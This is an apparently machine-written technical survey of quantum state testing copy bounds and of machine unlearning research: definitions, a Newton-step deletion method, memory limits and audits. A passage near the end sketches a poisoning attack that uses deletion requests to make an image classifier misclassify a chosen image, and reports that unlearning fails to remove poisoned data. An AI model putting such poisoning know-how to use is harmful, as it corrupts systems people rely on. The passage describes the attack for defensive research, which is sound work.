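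A laboratory can prepare fixed measurements once and reuse them for every test, whereas a random scheme needs new ones each time. For tomography, as for classical estimation, fixed measurements require no extra data. *Optimal Quantum State Testing Even with Limited Entanglement* (2026) notes that repeating one suitable measurement on every copy achieves the optimal rate.

Liu and Acharya prove the lower bounds by adapting chi-square contraction, the technique from the classical proofs. They replace the matrix H(W) with a map that describes how much of the difference between two states a measurement preserves. For random measurements, the number of copies needed is at least of order 4^N/α² divided by the map's Frobenius norm. For fixed measurements, it is at least of order 8^N/α² divided by the map's trace. For any measurement on one copy, the Frobenius norm is at most √(2^N) and the trace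 is at most 2^N, which gives the two rates above.

*Quantum state testing with restricted measurements* (Liu and Acharya, 2024) extends this to measurements with only k possible outcomes, as when a detector can count only a few photons. For k up to 2^N, certification takes 4^N/(α²√k) copies with random measurements and 8^N/(α²k) with fixed ones, so randomness helps most when k is small. With two outcomes and ten qubits, that is about 740,000 copies for random measurements and 540 million for fixed ones, ignoring constants and the factor 1/α².

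### Testing random settings for correlations

The limit on the number of outcomes does not explain the weakness of a Pauli setting, which has 2^N outcomes. For fixed Pauli settings, the worst states deviate from the maximally mixed one only in observables that involve all N qubits. There are 3^N of these, and each can be measured in only one setting. If n copies are divided evenly, each setting gets n/3^N, and chance changes each squared average by about 3^N/n. Over 3^N observables, this noise adds up to about √(3^N)·3^N/n, or (√27)^N/n. The squared deviations may total only α², so the test needs at least about (√27)^N/α² copies. Dividing the copies unevenly does not help, because the deviations can then lie in the settings that get the fewest copies.

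Acharya, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved this bound in *Near-Optimal Mixedness Testing with Pauli Measurements* and gave a simple fixed scheme that needs (√30)^N/α² copies. They also found that random settings reduce the number to about (√10)^N/α². The best earlier method, also by Yu, used random settings but gave information about only one observable per copy, and needed about 4^N/α² copies.

The new method looks for settings in which a deviation is visible. Each setting's score is the sum of the squared averages of all observables visible in it, with each square multiplied by 3^w for an observable of weight w, because such an observable is visible in only a share 3^(−w) of the settings. The mean score over all settings is zero for the maximally mixed state and at least α² for a state that the test should reject. A few settings may have very high scores, or many may have moderate ones.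 The experimenter does not know which, so the method searches at N levels. At level i, it draws about 3^i random settings, up to a factor that grows with N, and checks whether each has a score of at least about 3^i·α². High scores take fewer copies to detect, so the levels that try more settings use fewer copies on each.

Within a measurement setting, the method compares pairs of outcome strings. The classical uniformity test counts exact matches, but this method scores each pair by how many positions differ. For correlations between two qubits, a pair scores +1 if the strings agree in both positions or in neither, and −1 if they agree in one. The average score is zero for random strings and positive for correlated ones. The method makes a separate comparison for each group size w, which reduces the noise because each comparison covers only the C(N,w) groups of that size instead of all 2^N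 groups.

Each comparison takes about 3^w·√C(N,w)/(3^i·α²) copies. There are 3^i settings at that level, so the total is about 3^w·√C(N,w)/α². Apart from the factor 1/α², this is the square root of the term C(N,w)·9^w in the tomography calculation. This total is largest when w is about nine tenths of N, where it is close to (√10)^N/α². The paper also proved that no adaptive single-qubit scheme can do much better.

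The table's figure of 100,000 copies for ten qubits omits the proof's factor of N^5, which is also 100,000 for ten qubits. Ignoring constants, the method's guaranteed number of copies is lower than the simple fixed scheme's only above about 30 qubits, where (√10)^N is already about 10^15. The method may need far fewer copies in practice than guaranteed, but the theorem does not establish an advantage for devices small enough to test this way.

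### Pure states and larger systems

In every case, the number of copies needed grows exponentially with the number of qubits. For 50 qubits, even the random test would need about 10^25 copies. The bounds are also for the worst case. The hard states in the proofs are almost completely random, with weak correlations across most of their qubits. Experimenters usually try to prepare *pure* states, which have no randomness beyond what quantum mechanics makes unavoidable. A pure state of N qubits takes on the order of 2^N numbers to specify, compared with 4^N for a general state, and is much easier to learn.

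In *Nearly Time-Optimal Pure State Tomography with Pauli Measurements* (2026), Sabee Grewal and colleagues showed that about 2^N/α² copies are enough to estimate a pure state with Pauli measurements, up to logarithmic factors. This is roughly 1,000 for ten qubits, compared with 10 billion for an arbitrary state. For pure states, single-qubit measurements need nearly as few copies as the best joint measurements.

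Certifying a pure target can take even fewer copies. The usual measure of success is *fidelity*, the probability that the prepared state passes an ideal yes-or-no test for the target. *The Power of Two Bases* (2026) gives a method that works for nearly all pure targets and measures qubits separately. The number of copies needed grows only as the square of log N, but the method requires a way to look up the numbers that describe the target.

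In *Sublinear Copies Suffice for Fidelity Estimation with Pauli Measurements*, Acharya, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a method guaranteed to work for all targets. It estimates the fidelity of an N-qubit state to within α from fewer than about 2^(0.9675N)/α² copies, where earlier methods for arbitrary targets needed about 2^N/α². This reduces the number of copies by only a factor of about three at 50 qubits, but it shows that 2^N is not a fundamental limit. The measurement settings do not depend on the target, so an experimenter can collect the data first and choose the target later.

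## Can a trained model forget data without being retrained?

Machine unlearning is for people who withdraw their data after a company has trained a model on it. Local privacy and short messages instead limit what people reveal before anyone analyzes their data.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the California Consumer Privacy Act and a proposed Canadian law all require companies to delete people's data on request. In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) pointed out that these laws don't make clear whether a company must also change the models it trained on the data. Deleting the records alone may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the maker of a photo storage app to delete the data of users who had closed their accounts, along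 with the models and algorithms derived from the data. Sekhari and colleagues took this as a sign that companies must retrain their models without the deleted data, although the order came from a settlement with a single company.

Retraining a large model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, and the company has to keep its training data to do it. It could instead store backup models that each leave out some of the data, but the number of backups grows with the dataset. The aim of unlearning is to get nearly the same result as retraining with less computation and storage.

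### Defining unlearning

A learning algorithm A trains on a dataset S of n points and produces a model A(S), which consists of d numbers called parameters. The company may also store a summary of the data, T(S). When people ask it to remove a set U of up to m points, an unlearning algorithm Ā takes U, the model and the summary, and produces a new model. The pair of algorithms satisfies *(ε, δ)-unlearning* if, for every S and U and every set W of possible models,

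Pr[Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U)) ∈ W] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Someone who sees the final model can then hardly tell whether the company deleted U or never had it. The condition has the same form as differential privacy, but the algorithm knows which points it has to hide.

On the right-hand side, the model trained without U also goes through the unlearning step, with an empty request. The algorithm can therefore add all its random noise in that step. An earlier definition by Antonio Ginart and colleagues compared the unlearned model with the direct output of training, so training itself had to be noisy even if nobody asked for a deletion.

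An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same model satisfies the definition, so Sekhari and colleagues also required accuracy. The *excess risk* of a model is its average error on new data minus that of the best possible model. The *deletion capacity* is the largest m for which the expected excess risk is at most 0.01, even if the m deleted points are the worst possible choice.

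Earlier research had measured error on the remaining training data instead. The paper uses coin tosses to show the difference. Suppose a company estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from 1,000 tosses, 500 of which were heads, and stores only the average, 0.5. To delete some tosses, it subtracts them from the total and divides by the number left. This gives the average it would have computed without them, so ε and δ are both zero, and it works for up to 999 deletions. But if 100 tosses are deleted and all were heads, the estimate falls to 400/900, or about 0.44. This estimate fits the remaining data best but predicts future tosses less well. The excess risk here is the square of the estimate's error, so it reaches 0.01 when the estimate falls to 0.4, after about 167 heads are deleted.

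Acharya and his coauthors proved that for some learning problems, no algorithm can achieve a deletion capacity above a fixed fraction of n, even if it can use all the remaining data.

### One Newton step

One way to unlearn is to train with differential privacy from the start. If removing any m of the n training points would hardly change the distribution of the trained model, the company can leave the model as it is when a deletion request arrives. The drawback is that training must add enough noise to hide the effect of removing m points, which can move the best-fitting parameters by a distance of order m/n in any direction. Over d parameters, the noise adds up to a distance of about √d·m/n, which is small only if m is below about n/√d.

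Sekhari and colleagues reduced the noise by first correcting the model for the points that people actually delete. The *loss* measures how badly the model fits a data point, and training finds the parameters ŵ with the lowest average loss. The company stores ŵ and the *Hessian*, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at ŵ. The Hessian describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The company no longer needs the training data, but each deletion request must include the points to delete.

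When a request arrives, the algorithm subtracts the deleted points' share from the Hessian and rescales it, which gives the Hessian Ĥ for the remaining data. It then computes

w̄ = ŵ + (1/(n−m)) · Ĥ⁻¹ · (sum of the deleted points' gradients at ŵ).

A point's *gradient* is the slope of its loss. At ŵ the gradients of all n points add up to zero, so the deleted points' gradients determine the total slope of the loss on the remaining data. The formula is a Newton step, which treats this loss as a parabola with that slope and curvature and moves to its lowest point. Finally, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to every parameter.

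In the coin example, the loss is exactly a parabola. Each deleted head has a gradient of −1 and the Hessian is 2, so the formula gives 0.5 − 100/(900·2), or 0.44, the same answer as before. For other losses, the curvature changes along the step, so the result differs slightly from the retrained model. The step has a length of order m/n, and the error of a parabolic approximation grows with the square of that length, so the difference is of order (m/n)². The noise only has to hide this smaller difference. If people delete 1% of the data, the noise is of order 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

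The noise across d parameters now adds up to about √d·(m/n)², which stays small until m reaches about n/d^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a model with 10,000 parameters and a million training points can handle 100,000 deletions, compared with 10,000 through differential privacy. Its Hessian has 100 million entries, about 1% of the size of a dataset with a million records of 10,000 numbers each. Neither the storage nor the time per request depends on n. The slowest step is inverting the Hessian, which takes between d² and d^2.38 operations with the fastest known methods.

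The guarantee requires a *convex* loss, which has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. The loss and its curvature must also change smoothly as the parameters change. Logistic regression on bounded data meets these conditions, but neural networks do not. Halving the loss's minimum curvature multiplies the error bound by eight. If the loss has flat regions, the algorithm adds a penalty on large parameters so that the loss is curved everywhere.

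The 2021 analysis also assumes that all deletion requests arrive in one batch. *Online Learning and Unlearning* (2025) considers requests that arrive while a model is still learning from new data. At each request, its algorithm moves the model close to the best fit for the remaining data and adds noise. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) extends Newton-type methods to cases where the retrained model may be far from the original, and adapts the noise to the curvature of the loss.

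### Comparison with retraining

The 2021 paper compared its algorithm's accuracy with that of differential privacy. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, determined the maximum number of deletions the private approach can handle. If α is the permitted excess risk, the maximum is about nεα/√d for convex losses and nε√α/√d for strongly convex losses (those that curve upward everywhere), apart from a factor that depends on δ. They proved that no algorithm that stores only the model can do better in general. Storing only the model also avoids keeping a summary of the training data that could leak in a breach.

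The comparison with retraining came later. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, allowed the company to keep all its data and asked how small the excess risk can be after m deletions. The answer is of order

1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)),

up to a factor that depends on how unevenly the loss curves. The first term is the ordinary error from having only n samples, and the second is the cost of deletion. For retraining, this cost is (m/n)². With d = 10,000 and ε = 1, the exponential factor is 0.9998, so no algorithm can improve on retraining by more than a constant factor.

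The proof uses a more extreme version of the coin example. Most data points are zero, and the rest, a fraction of about m/(5n), all equal the same unknown vector. The deletion request removes every nonzero point, leaving only zeros whatever the vector was. A model that has properly forgotten the deleted points therefore cannot depend much on the vector. The true average does depend on it, and the resulting squared error is of order (m/n)².

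An algorithm can do substantially better than retraining only when ε is much larger than d. Regehr and colleagues gave one that, without a deletion request, usually returns a model close to the best fit but occasionally picks one from a wider region containing every model that m more data points could have produced. After a request, it can return a model close to the original, because that outcome was already possible without the deleted data. For a model with 10,000 parameters, however, such a large ε would allow probabilities to differ by a factor of more than e^10,000, so the algorithm would offer almost no guarantee of forgetting.

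They also improved the error bound for the 2021 algorithm. The table compares the methods for strongly convex losses, with a million data points, 10,000 parameters and ε = 1. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the 1/n term.

| Method | Excess risk from m deletions | What the company stores | Deletions at an excess risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | d·(m/n)²/ε² | Model | 1,000 |
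| Newton step | (m/n)² + d·(m/n)⁴/ε² | Model and Hessian | 31,000 |
| Retraining | (m/n)² | Model and all data | 100,000 |

The first two figures are lower than the earlier 10,000 and 100,000 because the earlier figures treated the permitted excess risk of 0.01 as a constant and left it out. The Newton step still allows far more deletions than differential privacy, but retraining is at least as accurate as either. The 2021 algorithm's only remaining advantage over retraining is that it needs less storage and time. Regehr and colleagues did not determine the best possible accuracy when storage and time are limited.

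### How much a company has to remember

The Hessian works as a compact summary because the losses in the 2021 paper are smooth. Removing a few points changes the model only slightly, and the Hessian can be used to predict that change. For other kinds of models, a small summary may not be enough.

In *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Garg, Sekhari and colleagues studied the task of checking whether any rule of a given type fits all the data left after deletions. Suppose each rule is a threshold that labels people with scores above it positive and people with scores below it negative. If nobody withdraws their data, it is enough to store the lowest positive score and the highest negative one. If the people with those scores withdraw, the check needs the next ones, and so on. Earlier research had shown that handling any number of deletions takes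 memory proportional to the whole dataset. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed that standard measures of how hard a class of rules is to learn do not predict how much memory unlearning requires.

They also found two ways to save memory. One is to allow at most m deletions. For rules that separate points in d dimensions with a flat boundary, the memory then grows roughly as d^m instead of with n, which helps only if m is small. The other is to give each person a short "ticket" of information to hand in with a deletion request. For thresholds, the company's memory and each ticket then need to grow only with the logarithm of n.

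*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) considers unlearning algorithms that receive only the trained model and the points to delete. If a threshold model stores only the lowest positive score, two datasets with the same lowest score produce the same model. Their second-lowest scores may be far apart, so retraining after the lowest score is deleted can give very different results. The unlearning algorithm cannot match both retrained models because it receives the same input in both cases. With a million possible scores and 1,000 data points, the ordinary model contains about 10 bits of information about the data, while a model that supports 100 deletions needs on the order of 1,000 bits.

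For the hard-margin support vector machine, a common classifier, the two retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart, so no useful algorithm of this kind can guarantee a fixed ε for every dataset, even for a single deletion.

### Deletion requests as an attack

*Hidden Poison* (2022), by Di, Douglas, Acharya, Kamath and Sekhari, showed that an attacker can use deletion requests to harm a model. The attacker contributes data that have little effect on the model's predictions until the attacker asks for some of them to be deleted. The model then misclassifies a particular test image that the attacker has chosen. The attack worked on CIFAR-10, Imagenette and Imagewoof, three standard image datasets. More faithful unlearning does not prevent it, because retraining without the withdrawn data can also trigger the misclassification.

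Companies might also want to use unlearning to remove harmful data they discover after training. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, again including Kamath and Sekhari, tested several practical methods designed for large neural networks in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). The methods had worked in other evaluations but failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoned data. The researchers concluded that such methods were not yet "ready for prime time" and offered limited benefit over retraining.

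### Guarantees for neural networks

The 2021 guarantee does not extend to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Storage would also be a problem, since the full Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10^18 entries. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) reports that most methods with a proven guarantee still require a convex loss or a single best model, and only a few cover losses that are truly non-convex.

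Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested methods with and without such guarantees on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, and on text by Shakespeare. In each run, they trained a model on the retained data plus a random half of some candidate batches, then used an unlearning method to remove that half. An auditor then guessed from the final model which candidate batches it had been trained on. If ε is small, these guesses can be only slightly better than chance, so a high success rate shows that ε is large.

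For two methods with proven guarantees, noisy fine-tuning and "rewind-to-delete", the audit found only very small lower bounds on ε, consistent with the guarantees. Methods without guarantees did much worse. They included Hessian-based updates, further training on the retained data, and training to increase the error on the deleted data. Their lower bounds often exceeded 50, and an ε of 50 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 10^21.

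Passing the audit does not prove that a method works, because a better auditor might still find traces of the deleted data. The proof for rewind-to-delete assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset, but large models normally train on small batches. Both test datasets are tiny compared with the training data of a large language model, so the audit does not show that either method would be practical at that scale.

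Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan argued in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) that the standard definition of unlearning has made efficient algorithms hard to develop because it requires protection against an attacker who can recover all the remaining training data as well as the model. They proposed a definition that accounts for the system an attacker would actually face.

### Public position on data deletion and AI

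In the 2021 paper, Acharya and his co-authors wrote that legislators had "wisely" introduced laws requiring companies to delete data on request, and argued that this duty may extend to trained models. He has no known public statements on AI risk, alignment or broader questions of AI governance.
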